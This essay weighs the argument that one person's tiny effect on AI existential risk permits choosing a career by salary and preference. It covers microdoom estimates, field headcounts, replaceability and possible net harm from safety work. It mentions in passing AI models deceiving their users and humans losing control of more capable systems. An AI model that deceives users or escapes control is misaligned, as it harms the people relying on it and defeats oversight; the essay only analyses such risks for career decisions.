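# If One Person Can Make Little Difference to AI Risk, May They Choose a Career by Preference and Salary?

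## The argument and its four premises

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A world war that killed hundreds of millions would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. Some researchers think that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, for instance if people build systems more capable than themselves and then lose control of them. A small profession now does AI safety work, which is research, policy or support work that aims to lower the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. An engineer who tests whether a model deceives its users does AI safety work, and so does the person who runs that engineer's payroll. The technical work is hard partly because, as the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours explains in *AI safety technical research*, a helpful technique must leave a system useful enough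 to compete with less safe ones and must keep working as systems improve.

Most people who take AI risk seriously work in other fields. Many of them ask themselves whether they ought to change jobs, and one common answer is that they need not, because one person can do so little. The small-impact argument is a worked-out version of that answer. It starts from "I can make little difference to AI risk" and ends at "I may choose by preference and salary, and donate". Philosophers have discussed similar arguments for decades, mostly with examples about voting, famine relief and pollution.

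### An engineer's question

A machine learning engineer with a remote job asked the question in almost the same words on two online forums. These were LessWrong, which covers reasoning and AI risk, and the EA Forum, which serves effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with their time and money. The engineer's priorities were remote work, a high salary and impact, in that order. A few years earlier, the engineer had read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on machines that surpass human intelligence, and had become afraid that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks) might end humanity. That fear had led to a career in machine learning, but blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies, now seemed the better choice.

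The engineer's main reason was that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind, which they thought were making the important discoveries, all wanted their staff on site. They concluded that someone who refused to work in an office would never belong to a team that reached a fundamental breakthrough. Most blockchain jobs were remote, so the same person could contribute more there. The engineer also doubted the risk itself. They saw some signs of it but no clear path to AGI, and thought fear of extinction by AI might turn out to be like fear of an alien invasion. They could stay in ordinary machine learning until remote safety jobs appeared, but if no breakthrough came for thirty or forty years, they might spend their working life keeping their skills sharp for a problem they never worked on.

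On the EA Forum, the only person to answer recommended 80,000 Hours and its reviews of high-impact careers, but granted that people are free to do what they want. A LessWrong commenter objected that blockchain had no bearing on the engineer's stated worry, since it hardly matters who holds power once humanity is extinct. The engineer's remaining reasons were a strong preference for remote work and a belief that AI safety was out of reach. The commenter therefore advised applying for jobs in both fields, insisting on fully remote work and taking the best-paid offer. The engineer could then give some of the money to whichever organisation had the best chance of making a difference to AI safety. The commenter summarised this advice as "follow your preferences".

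This advice was conditional. The commenter reasoned from the engineer's belief without claiming it was true. The engineer had expected "low to no impact" *given* a preference for remote work, but the commenter left out that condition and wrote that the engineer did not expect to make any difference in AI safety. Without the condition, the reasoning applies to many people besides an engineer who prefers remote work.

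### The premises

Neither party set the reasoning out step by step. To get from the starting point to the advice takes four premises:

1. My work will almost certainly not change whether AI causes an existential catastrophe.
2. If so, AI risk gives me no weighty reason to prefer one job to another.
3. Without such a reason, preference and pay may decide.
4. A donation does whatever else concern about AI risk requires of me.

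The argument assumes that the risk is real. It does not depend on the engineer's doubts about the risk, and someone who thinks there is no risk could justify taking the same job with a much shorter argument.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim about the size of one career's effect. The words "almost certainly" allow for a small chance of success.

Premise 2 moves from that claim about effects to a claim about reasons, and most of the philosophical dispute is over this step. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, the philosopher Julia Nefsky (2023) explains why the step is tempting. If things will go the same whether or not you act, your act looks superfluous to the goal, and it is hard to see why you should give anything up for it. Someone who takes a large pay cut for a safety job, but doesn't change the risk, seems to have given up the money for nothing.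 Nefsky is concerned with choices where serious harm could be avoided if enough people chose one way, though no single choice seems to matter. She holds that morality should be able to give each person a good reason to choose that way, but it is difficult to say what the reason is. Premise 2 rules out only "weighty" reasons, so one could accept it and still let AI risk break a tie between two jobs one liked equally.

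Premise 3 gives a permission. Nobody has to chase the salary; the claim is only that it would not be wrong to. It takes for granted that nothing else of weight bears on the choice, which will be false for some people, since a job can do harm of its own and AI is not the only problem in the world. (The engineer, who hoped to do some good through blockchain, plainly did not think that impact stopped counting once AI was off the table.)

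Premises 1 to 3 are enough for the conclusion about jobs. Premise 4 is for people who take the comfortable job but still feel obliged to help with the problem. The commenter introduced the idea of donating, which the engineer had not mentioned, and suggested giving only "some amount". That is much looser than earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate a large part of the pay. Whatever the amount, a defender of premise 4 has to explain how one donor's money can matter if one worker's labour cannot.

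The conclusion could be true even if one of the premises is false. Suppose a particular engineer could do a great deal about AI risk, so that premise 1 is false of that person. They might still be permitted to take the job they like better because morality leaves people some room to run their own lives. But that would be a different argument, and it could not appeal to how little one person can do.

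### Four things "little difference" can mean

People who say "I can make little difference" may have different facts in mind, and an answer to one version can fail against another. The philosopher Jonathan Glover sorted such excuses in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". Some people, he observed, say that their act will not matter *much* because the problem is so large, as when they call a gift to charity a drop in the ocean. Others say that it will not matter *at all*, either because someone else will do the thing if they don't, or because one person never changes anything, which is what people say about voting.

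A single vote has **a tiny chance of a large effect**. It will almost certainly not change the result, but if it did, it would decide the whole election. An AI researcher may be in the same position, very likely to retire without having altered the outcome but with some small chance of finding something that does. The standard tool for such cases is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion lives has an expected value of 8,000 lives, even though by far the most likely result is that the attempt saves nobody.

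**A certain but tiny effect** occurs in Nefsky's main example, which comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in the desert, and ten thousand people nearby each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart that will carry it to the men. If you add your pint, every man is certain to get an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, about one drop, which seems too little for any of them to feel. An earlier survey article by Nefsky, which the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) discusses, explicitly distinguishes cases where a person has an extremely small chance of making a difference from cases where a person has a chance of making only a very small difference.

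AI risk fits the desert example awkwardly. A safety engineer may be certain to add something to the world's stock of tests and tools, just as the pint is certain to add to the water in the cart. But humanity either survives or it doesn't, so if the engineer's small addition affects survival at all, it does so by slightly changing the probability. The engineer then has a tiny chance of making a large difference, rather than the certainty of making a tiny one.

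The same feature weakens a familiar reply. The course notes in Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019) explain what Glover called a "size illusion", in which a person correctly sees that a donation will make no significant difference to a famine, then infers that it will make no significant difference to anyone, when it may well save somebody's life. This mistake is easy to correct in the case of famine, because a donation can feed one person while others go hungry. But nobody can save just one person from human extinction, so showing that a small contribution to AI safety is larger than it looks requires an argument about probabilities.

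The size of a contribution also depends on whether one measures the average effect or the marginal effect. Suppose that ten testers at a laboratory together find 100 dangerous flaws a year, and that an eleventh brings the total to 103. The average effect is the group's total effect divided by its number of members, which was ten flaws per tester before the eleventh joined. The marginal effect is what one more person adds, given what the others already do, which here is three flaws. Dividing a field's achievements by its headcount gives the average, which may be much higher or lower than what the next recruit would add. It can be lower because some teams work badly until they reach a certain size.

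Even the figure of three flaws may be too high, because it may include **an effect someone else would have had anyway**. Glover's example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons and says, truthfully, that another scientist would do it otherwise. However important the work is, the scientist's counterfactual effect is small. The forum essay *What Does Make a Difference?* describes this effect as what would happen with your action minus what would happen without it. The eleventh tester's counterfactual effect on the total is three flaws a year only if the job would otherwise have stayed unfilled. If the laboratory would have hired a runner-up who found two extra flaws a year, the effect is one flaw a year.

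The essay then applies the subtraction to a vote and concludes that your vote makes no difference, because the same candidates win whether or not you turn out. This is sound after the count, when everyone knows the margin. But someone choosing a career doesn't know how things will turn out, so they need the *expected* counterfactual effect. To find it, they do the subtraction for each way things might go and weight the results by their probability. A choice that will very probably make no difference can still have an expected effect above zero.

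Finally, **an effect may be small only because of conditions one sets oneself**. A surgeon who will operate only on Tuesday mornings will save few lives, but that is very little evidence of how many lives a surgeon can save. Glover's classification does not include this kind of small effect, perhaps because it hardly seems like an excuse unless the condition is left out.

### Which one the engineer meant

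In the posts, the engineer attributed the expected lack of impact to a self-imposed condition, the refusal to work in an office, and said that remote work mattered more to them than impact. The engineer also reasoned partly like the voter, measuring impact by membership of a team that makes a fundamental breakthrough, a standard by which ordinary, useful safety engineering counts for nothing. But the engineer never suggested that another candidate would do the work just as well, or that the contribution would be certain but too small to notice.

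In this version of the argument, the engineer's effect is small because of their preference for remote work, and they may indulge that preference because the effect is small. This is a problem for premise 3, because it is unclear whether a preference can have both roles.

It also matters how far the condition really shut the engineer out. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, which collects vacancies its editors consider high-impact, has listed a machine learning post in AI safety at Gray Swan, in Pittsburgh or remote, at $160,000 to $257,000, and another machine learning post at 10a Labs, remote within the United States, at $130,000 to $200,000. Either job would meet the engineer's first two wishes and arguably the third. However, two listings do not show that such jobs are common. Another engineer, with two to three years in the industry, asked for leads on LessWrong in a post whose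 title begins *Are there any AI safety relevant fully remote roles suitable*, and reported that most of the jobs 80,000 Hours advertised were not remote and that the remote ones were mostly open applications, for no particular vacancy.

Someone can also keep the condition and give up the conclusion. The software engineer who asked *Do any AI alignment orgs hire remotely?* had once planned the next career move as a mock database query that selected from the big technology companies, kept only the remote jobs, and sorted them by team fit and then salary. The LessWrong commenter had recommended more or less the same plan, with a donation added. The engineer had since lost interest in that plan and was looking for direct work on AI alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make systems pursue the goals their designers intend, but still wanted only remote jobs. The engineer asked the question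 because the alignment organisations' own job pages had turned up nothing suitable.

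## How much one career is estimated to change AI risk

Several people have tried to estimate the effect described in premise 1, as the chance that one person's career averts an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Their estimates range from about one in 100 million to about one in 3,500. All of them are compatible with the "almost certainly" in premise 1, but the highest is nearly 30,000 times the lowest, so readers need to examine the inputs to judge how small "little difference" is.

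### A model that counts in microdooms

A microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe. Someone who lowers that probability from 10% to 9.9999% has averted one microdoom. The unit refers to the total probability that the catastrophe ever happens, not the risk in a particular year, which can confuse people who compare estimates. Two people may agree that a project makes the next ten years safer by a certain amount, but if one expects the dangerous period to last ten years and the other a thousand, they will credit the project with very different numbers of microdooms.

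The simplest model that uses the unit, which appeared on the EA Forum, has three inputs. The AI safety field has 350 people, its ideal size would be 100,000, and a field of that size would cut existential risk by 20 percentage points (from 30% to 10%, say). The benefit grows with the logarithm of the headcount, so each new person adds a little less than the one before. A formula that fits this description is:

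Risk reduction from a field of N people = 0.2 × ln(N) ÷ ln(100,000)

With 100,000 people the two logarithms cancel and the field achieves the full 20 points. To find what one more person adds to a field of 350, subtract the reduction at 350 from the reduction at 351:

0.2 × ln(351/350) ÷ ln(100,000) = 0.2 × 0.002853 ÷ 11.513 = 0.0000496

That is a little under 50 millionths. The model's published result is 49 microdooms per career, or about a one in 20,000 chance that the extra person makes the difference between catastrophe and survival.

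On a logarithmic curve, every doubling of the field reduces risk by the same amount, which is 1.2 percentage points with these inputs. Growing from 50,000 people to 100,000 therefore has the same effect as growing from 350 to 700, but takes 50,000 recruits instead of 350. This makes one person's effect almost exactly inversely proportional to the size of the field. With 1,100 people, a more recent count, the same calculation gives 15.8 microdooms per person, or about one chance in 63,000.

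The "ideal size" has little influence on the result, although it sounds like the wildest of the three guesses. If it were ten million instead of 100,000, the original estimate would drop only from 50 microdooms to 35. The assumed 20-point reduction in risk matters much more, because the result is directly proportional to it. It also requires the risk to be above 20% to begin with. If the risk were 3%, an ideal field could remove at most 3 points, and a new recruit to a field of 1,100 would avert at most 2.4 microdooms.

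### How many people already do this work

The answer depends heavily on how many people work on AI safety, and that number is uncertain. The figure of 1,100 comes from a September 2025 tally of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff, up from about 400 in total in 2022. The tally covers only people at organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety, so it misses, for example, a university researcher who splits their time between safety and other work on language models. It also includes some staff of broad policy institutes who spend much of their time on other questions.

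For these reasons the true number is probably higher. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article for 80,000 Hours, calls 1,100 a likely undercount and estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. Qureshi points out that the field is still small compared with environmental work, where the Nature Conservancy, just one of many organisations, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and argues that each additional person can make a bigger difference in such a neglected field. In the logarithmic model, an additional person also makes a bigger difference when the field is small, but this advantage shrinks quickly as the field grows. With 3,000 people in the field, one more career is worth 5.8 microdooms, about an eighth of the original figure.

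Safety staff at the large AI companies are especially hard to count. When the companies declined to give figures, a columnist for the Indian business newspaper Mint asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai to work them out from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public sources. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that Glass.ai estimated 373 people in full-time safety work among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Glass.ai attributed 119 of them to Anthropic, where the 2025 tally had 40. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all told the columnist that the estimates were too low. But Glass.ai defined safety broadly enough to include people who protect users' mental health, and much of that work has little to do with extinction.

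The field is also growing. The tally's historical data fit growth of about 21% a year in technical staff, and demand may be rising faster. In October 2026, the South Korean newspaper 세계일보 reported in *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들* that hiring demand for AI safety roles had risen 91% in a year, according to LinkedIn, whose count again includes people who build safeguards into products. Safety papers also rose from 0.3% of accepted papers at three leading machine learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, according to an automated classification of titles and abstracts. Fewer than one in six of the 2026 safety papers that could be checked had a traceable link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder, which suggests that much of the relevant workforce now works outside the organisations in the tally.

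Someone who joins the field today will spend most of their career in a larger one, so an estimate that uses the current headcount slightly overstates their impact. An older calculator for the same purpose instead has users enter the size of the safety community when the risky systems are developed. A commenter objected that this could understate the impact of joining now, because early work may be worth more per person. Some research has to happen in sequence, and adding people later can't make up for a missing first step.

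### The average researcher and the next one

The same EA Forum post has a second model, which starts from the fact that researchers differ enormously in what they achieve. In it, output follows a Pareto distribution, a lopsided pattern that economists use to describe wealth, with 10% of the people responsible for 90% of the total. The field again has 350 members, and together they lower existential risk by 10 percentage points. In the published results a researcher at the 10th percentile averts 14 microdooms, one in the middle averts 31, and one at the 90th percentile averts 269. The mean is 286, so more than nine researchers in ten fall below the average. (An exact Pareto curve with that degree of concentration gives lower figures for most people, with a median of about 25 and a 90th percentile near 118, which makes the gap between the typical researcher and the mean wider still.)

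Of these figures, a newcomer with no information about their own prospects should use the mean. They should treat themselves as a random draw from the field, and the expected value of a random draw is the mean, however few people reach it. Most people have some information, though. A candidate with published research and an offer from a leading doctoral programme has better prospects than one without, and both will learn more from a few months in the field. Personal fit, meaning how well someone is likely to do in a job compared with others who might do it, could shift the estimate by a factor of ten or more in this model.

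A second problem with the figure of 286 microdooms is that it is an average, 10 percentage points of risk reduction divided among 350 people, while a person deciding whether to join the field needs the marginal effect. The two can differ widely. In the logarithmic model, 350 people together reduce risk by 10.2 percentage points, almost the same total as in the Pareto model. That is an average of 291 microdooms per person, but the next recruit adds only 50. The average is higher because it includes the work of the pioneers, who in this model took the most valuable opportunities.

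A commenter raised this objection in 2022 against an earlier table of estimates, which showed the value of a safety career under different opinions about AI. For scenarios where safety work mattered, the table's creator gave the research community a 10% chance of averting a disaster that would otherwise happen, then divided that chance by the expected number of researchers. The commenter replied that a community of 500 surely has much more than half the chance of a community of 1,000, so the second 500 researchers add less than the first. The creator accepted the point and added a correction. The user estimates how much worse the community would do at half its size, and the table fits a curve of diminishing returns to that estimate to calculate the contribution of one extra person.

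Diminishing returns are a reasonable default assumption, but they need not hold. Another commenter imagined someone who thinks that no single researcher could make advanced AI safe but that an organisation of the right people might. On that view, early recruits achieve almost nothing by themselves and later ones complete the team, so the marginal effect could exceed the average for a while. The EA Forum post that introduced the microdoom models also includes a version with constant returns, in which growth from 350 people to 10,000 lowers risk by 10 percentage points and each recruit lowers it by about 10 microdooms.

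### A deliberately sceptical estimate

These models assume a high level of risk, so they are unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks the danger is slight. Hazem (2026), a first-year university student choosing between AI safety and entrepreneurship, tried to estimate a lower bound in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, using inputs meant to be as modest as a reasonable person could make them. The only earlier attempt Hazem knew of was the 2022 table, which was more optimistic and counted a great many future people.

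Hazem multiplies several factors, starting with a 0.75% probability of an AI catastrophe. The second factor is how much research lowers that probability, which Hazem puts at a 5% relative reduction (from 10% to 9.5%, for example) each time the world's cumulative research effort doubles. The third is the newcomer's share of that effort. A student who graduates in 2029 has about 3.6 working years before artificial general intelligence arrives. Hazem thinks the career ends then, because AI will either solve the remaining problems or kill everyone. Beginners also produce less than the average researcher, so those 3.6 years count as 1.7, out of a field total of roughly 15,000. Hazem keeps only 30% of the result, to allow for the chance that someone else would have done the job, and multiplies by about 90 billion people, which is today's population plus a heavily discounted number of future people.

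Finally, Hazem converts lives into money at $4,000 each. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates that its top recommendations save a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,500. By this estimate, the career is equal to $13.6 million in donations to those charities. To match it by donating every year until artificial general intelligence arrives, the student would have to give about $5.1 million a year. That figure allows for the possibility that powerful AI makes some of the donations redundant.

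Five million dollars a year sounds like a refutation of premise 1, but the probability behind it is minute. At $4,000 a life, $13.6 million corresponds to 3,400 lives, and 3,400 out of 90 billion is about 0.04 microdooms. In other words, this career has about one chance in 26 million of averting the catastrophe, and all the rest of its value comes from the number of people at stake. (The listed inputs, combined on a logarithmic curve, give only about half of Hazem's total, so the spreadsheet must combine them in some other way. A factor of two hardly matters here.)

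One of the inputs was also wrong. Hazem had attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. In May 2026 a member pointed out that the group's published estimate was 25%, and that a January 2026 forecast Hazem had cited for the arrival of artificial general intelligence did not exist. Hazem had used a language model to find sources and no longer knew where the 0.75% came from. Hazem left the article as it was, warned that other numbers in it might be wrong, and now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The Samotsvety member thought most of the other inputs looked reasonable. Replacing 0.75% with 25% and keeping the other inputs the same would multiply the result by 33, to about 1.3 microdooms and $170 million a year.

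The 0.75% is still usable because it lies between two other forecasts that Hazem reports. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with a record of predicting world events accurately) put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while specialists in the risks under discussion put it at 3%. The median estimate in a later survey of 2,778 AI researchers was 5%. Using the superforecasters' number lowers Hazem's $5.1 million a year to about $2.5 million.

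Another rough estimate, which appeared on LessWrong in April 2026, has a low case and a median case. In the low case, the whole field has a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1 percentage point, and 10,000 researchers share the credit for 20 years of work. In the median case, the field has a 50% chance of cutting it by 5 points, and 2,500 researchers share the credit for five years of work. The original results are in years of human life saved. Without that conversion, they are comparable with the other models, at 0.01 microdooms per researcher in the low case and 10 in the median case. These are again averages that don't account for diminishing returns.

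| Estimate | Main assumptions | Microdooms per career | Average or marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic model, original | 350 people; 20 points at ideal size | 49 | Marginal |
| Logarithmic model, 2025 headcount | 1,100 people; 20 points at ideal size | 16 | Marginal |
| Logarithmic model, larger headcount | 3,000 people; 20 points at ideal size | 6 | Marginal |
| Pareto model | 350 people; 10 points in total | 31 (median), 286 (mean) | Average |
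| Linear model | 10 points from growth to 10,000 people | 10 | Both |
| LessWrong, low case | 10,000 people; 1% chance of 1 point | 0.01 | Average |
| LessWrong, median case | 2,500 people; 50% chance of 5 points | 10 | Average |
| Hazem, as published | 0.75% risk; 3.6 working years | 0.04 | Marginal |
| Hazem, with 25% risk | 25% risk; 3.6 working years | 1.3 | Marginal |

The rows measure slightly different things. Hazem's figures are for a beginner with a short career and include a 70% deduction for replaceability, which the other rows leave out. Without that deduction, Hazem's figures would be about 0.13 and 4.

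### The number nobody has measured

Most of the disagreement in the table comes down to one question, which is how much the risk falls when safety work doubles. Suppose the risk is r, and each doubling of the field removes a fraction s of it. With N people already in the field, one more person lowers the risk by approximately

r × s ÷ (0.69 × N)

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Take a risk of 25%, a reduction of 5% per doubling and a field of 1,100, and the answer is 16 microdooms, the same as the logarithmic model gives with that headcount. This is no accident. The model's 1.2 points per doubling are what a 5% relative reduction amounts to when the risk is about 24%. So two estimates that look independent rest on nearly the same assumption about how well research works, and their agreement is no evidence that the assumption is right.

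The 5% figure has little evidence behind it. The commenter who objected to the 2022 table suggested thinking in doublings, and gave a relative reduction of 5% to 10% per doubling as an illustration. Hazem found no other framework and used the bottom of that range as the default, while stating that nobody had measured it. Users of the older calculator enter the same quantity, expressed as the percentage of bad scenarios that doubling the safety community would avert. One early user said this had only replaced confusion about the original question with confusion about the new one. The calculator's makers replied that people can at least form a direct intuition about the new question, and they expected the resulting estimate to be right to within a few orders of magnitude.

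It is hard to see how anyone could measure this effect. A drug trial compares patients who took the drug with patients who didn't, but there is only one world, and an existential catastrophe would happen in it at most once. Researchers can measure intermediate results, such as how often a training method stops a model from deceiving its users. To estimate the probability of catastrophe from these results, they would have to know whether the method still works on much more capable systems, whether companies would use it, and whether deception would otherwise have caused the catastrophe. Evidence on any of these questions would narrow the range of estimates but wouldn't yield a figure per doubling.

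The factors in Hazem's estimate multiply, so a low enough value for the effect of research on the risk would overturn the result by itself. Hazem says instead that someone would have to hold many of six beliefs at once to reject a safety career, among them that the risk is below the superforecasters' estimate and that a new researcher is highly replaceable. Suppose a doubling of research lowers the risk by 0.05% instead of 5%, and Hazem's other inputs stay the same. The career's value then falls about a hundredfold, to something like $50,000 a year, which a well-paid engineer could give away. Someone might well believe research has so little effect, for instance because they think the outcome depends on a few decisions by governments and company heads, which research hardly influences.

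The uncertainty runs in both directions, so a doubling could also be worth 20%. When an input could be anywhere from almost nothing to a great deal, the expected value depends mostly on the high possibilities, so not knowing the input doesn't mean it is probably zero. Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, argued in 2011 that charity estimates built from guesses should be pulled back towards what one would have expected before making them, and that people who try to do this usually don't pull them back far enough. GiveWell had found that closer study of a charity tended to uncover unwarranted optimism. That was in global health, where charities can count deaths and correct their mistakes. Safety researchers have no such check, so the adjustment probably ought to be larger for them, although it doesn't give a particular number either.

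### Fewer working years

The estimates use separate forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. In Hazem's model, the arrival date determines the length of the career, and an earlier date reduces a beginner's output disproportionately. Based on Norwegian data on academic productivity, Hazem assigns a new researcher 0.3 of an average researcher's output in each of the first two years, 0.7 in the third and fourth, and 0.8 from then on. The student with 3.6 years therefore produces 2 × 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.7, or about as much as an average researcher produces in 1.7 years. If artificial general intelligence came one year sooner, the student would lose 28% of the working time but about 40% of the output, because the lost year is one of the more productive ones.

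A person who took a safety job at the beginning of 2027 would have six years before the same arrival date, about the beginning of 2033. They would produce 3.6 average years of work, twice the student's total, even with no credit for earlier experience in industry. If the date were around 2040, as on the slowest of Hazem's timelines, the student would produce about seven average years. The engineer who posted on the two forums had the opposite worry, that no breakthrough would come for thirty or forty years. On this way of counting, a longer wait gives a career more time to contribute, though the field will also grow in the meantime.

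Two considerations help offset the working years lost to a short timeline. The rest of the field has less time as well, so each year of work makes up a larger share of everything done before advanced AI arrives. Many people who expect it soon also think it more dangerous, which raises the first factor in the chain. In addition, people may need safety work on increasingly powerful systems for years after advanced AI arrives, so Hazem's assumption that a career stops counting on that day is open to doubt. Anyone who rejects the assumption would count those years too.

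### Whether the effect is good or bad

Every figure so far depends on the assumption that safety work lowers the risk. In the comments on Hazem's article, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction by AI, said that the hard part was making sure the effect was good rather than bad. He thought it very hard to have no effect. In his view, even worthless research does harm because it takes up attention, and researchers who exaggerate their results encourage false hope. He also thought it obvious that what a person does in AI will outweigh everything else they do in their life. These claims contradict both the idea that one person makes little difference and the idea that a safety career must at least be harmless.

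Michael Dickens, another commenter, said the model's biggest omission was the possibility of net harm. Dickens believed that much past safety research had sped up AI development by making AI easier to sell, and that theoretical work with no commercial use would have been better. Dickens was less sure that practical work on current models crowds out research that would matter more for far more capable ones. Well-meant work can also backfire in other ways. Visible safety teams can lead politicians to think the problem is being handled. Publicity about the power of advanced AI can draw people into building it. And if researchers keep fixing small failures, the public may never see the alarming but survivable accident that would have led it to take precautions.

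Suppose safety work has a probability p of being harmful on balance, and the harm would be as large as the benefit would otherwise have been. The expected effect is then the original estimate multiplied by 1 − 2p. Hazem suggested, as a first attempt, a 90% chance that each doubling lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%, which gives an expected reduction of 8% instead of 10%. With a 40% chance of harm, the logarithmic model's estimate drops from 16 microdooms to about 3, and at 50% it falls to zero. If the harm would be three times as large as the benefit, a 25% chance of it cancels the whole expected gain.

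Some estimates of p exist, though they are also guesses. A third commenter, Mo Putera, pointed Hazem to a cost-effectiveness model by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. By default, it gives a small AI safety project a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and a 70% chance of a good effect if it has any. Out of a thousand such projects, 964 would do nothing, about 25 would help and about 11 would do harm. This is almost the opposite of Yudkowsky's view that neutrality is hard to achieve, and it fits premise 1 much better. Putera concluded that anyone averse to risk should prioritise working out whether a project would help or harm. Dickens's more practical advice was not to start a career in AI safety without a theory of why such work had done harm in the past and how to avoid repeating it. In the model, someone who follows this advice lowers p for their own career, whatever it may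 be for the field as a whole.

The EA Forum essay *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* goes further and argues that we don't know how to estimate p at all. It appeals to "complex cluelessness", which means having serious reasons on both sides of a question about long-run consequences and no way to weigh them. One of its examples is that Open Philanthropy's early grant of millions of dollars to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, may have increased the risk of extinction by helping to build a company that later moved towards making profits. Another is that humanity might survive and then spread factory farming through space, so preventing extinction could lead to enormous suffering.

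The grant to OpenAI concerns whether an action lowers the probability of catastrophe, so it belongs in p. Factory farming in space concerns whether humanity's survival would be good, which affects the value of a microdoom but not the number of microdooms. The small-impact argument assumes that an existential catastrophe would be terrible, so its defenders can use the grant example but not the factory farming one.

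They also have to decide what kind of uncertainty they are claiming. A commenter on *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* noticed that the essay moves between two positions. The first is that safety work is slightly more likely to help than to harm, say 51% to 49%, in which case its expected value can still be calculated but is much smaller. The second is that no probability can be assigned, so the calculation can't be done. The essay recommends spreading one's efforts across several causes. The commenter replied that only the first position could support this, since a person with no idea whether a cause does good has no reason to back it at all. The writer conceded the inconsistency and chose the second position, then leaned towards actions with short chains of consequences, such as caring for one's family, but admitted that even those might have unforeseeable effects.

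Neither position makes an ordinary job in AI a safe default. If safety research does harm by making AI easier to sell, a machine learning engineer who improves commercial products does the same kind of harm without the intended safety benefit. If nobody can tell whether safety work raises or lowers the risk, the engineer's effect on it is unknown too.

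## Whether someone else would do the same job

Most of the estimates above give the effect of adding one person to the AI safety field, but accepting a job does not always add a person. If an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken the job, the field may gain nothing. This possibility is the strongest support for premise 1, because it applies even if the job is important and the risk is easy to reduce.

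Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the same job about as well if you did not take it. Philosophers call the general case pre-emption.

### George and the chemical weapons

*Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh, 2023) defines a pre-emption case as one in which, if you don't act, someone else will do something similar with equivalent consequences. Your act then makes no difference to the outcome, however large its effect appears. The standard example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. It resembles Glover's case of the chemical weapons scientist, but Williams's scientist, George, thinks nobody should do such research. George learns that another scientist will take the job if he refuses. If the other scientist would do equivalent research, the weapons programme will go on the same way whatever George decides.

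Philosophers often answer "my act makes no difference" by pointing out that one more act, like one more vote, might push the total past the threshold at which the outcome changes. Venkatesh explains why this reply doesn't work in George's case. The research is certain to go ahead whether or not George accepts the job, because someone else will take it if he refuses. His choice therefore makes no expected difference, however high the stakes. The same would be true of a safety researcher if someone equally good were certain to take their place, even if the work saved eight billion lives.

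George's case stipulates a certainty about his rival that real cases seldom have. Venkatesh accepts that George might not be sure of his rival. In that case the expected effect of taking the job looks harmful, though a rival might also do more dangerous research than George would, and the two possibilities could cancel out. Venkatesh's discussion of climate change gives a more typical case, in which others only partly offset what one person does. Under a scheme that caps emissions and lets firms trade permits, a household that cuts its emissions frees up permits for somebody else to use. But some emissions need no permit, so emitting a tonne less probably lowers the world's total by less than a tonne. Safety jobs are similar when employers have money for a fixed number of posts. A person who turns one down frees it for the next candidate, so the field probably loses only part of what that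 person would have contributed.

### Putting numbers on a replacement

Suppose an AI safety organisation offers you a post. If you decline, there is a 70% chance that it hires someone 80% as productive as you, and a 30% chance that it hires nobody. In the first case your acceptance adds the missing 20% of your output, and in the second it adds all of it:

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.44

Your effect in a job is 44% of what you appear to do. *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), a podcast conversation between two 80,000 Hours staff members, calls this fraction the replaceability factor. The name is confusing because the factor is low when you are easy to replace. If *p* is the chance that somebody else would otherwise fill the post and *r* is that person's productivity as a share of yours, the factor is 1 − *pr*.

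Only extreme values bring the factor close to zero. If a replacement is 95% likely and would be 95% as productive as you, you still add about 10% of your output. For that share to fall below 1%, both numbers have to be about 99.5%. The factor can also be negative. If the runner-up was certain to get the job and would have been 10% better than you, your acceptance reduces the field's output by a tenth of yours. This can easily happen when employers can't tell the candidates apart.

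So far the calculation ignores what the runner-up does after losing the job to you. In his thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Benjamin Todd (2012), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, calls the comparison between you and your immediate replacement the Simple Analysis. He objects that it leaves out a chain of replacements, in which the runner-up takes another job and displaces a third person, who takes another, and so on. The chain may end at a post that would have stayed empty. The EA Forum essay *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* argues that, when skills are rare, even if several people applied for the job you took, one of them is now free to take a job that nobody would otherwise have filled.

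Your effect is larger if the person you displace takes a similar safety job. There is a 70% chance that you displace someone, and that person's output is 80% of yours. If they have the same odds of displacing someone in their next job, they add 44% of their output there. This adds 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.44, or about 0.25, to your effect, raising the total from 0.44 to 0.69. If every displaced person takes another safety job, the total is exactly 1, so you add the equivalent of your full output to the field, although part of it appears in other people's jobs.

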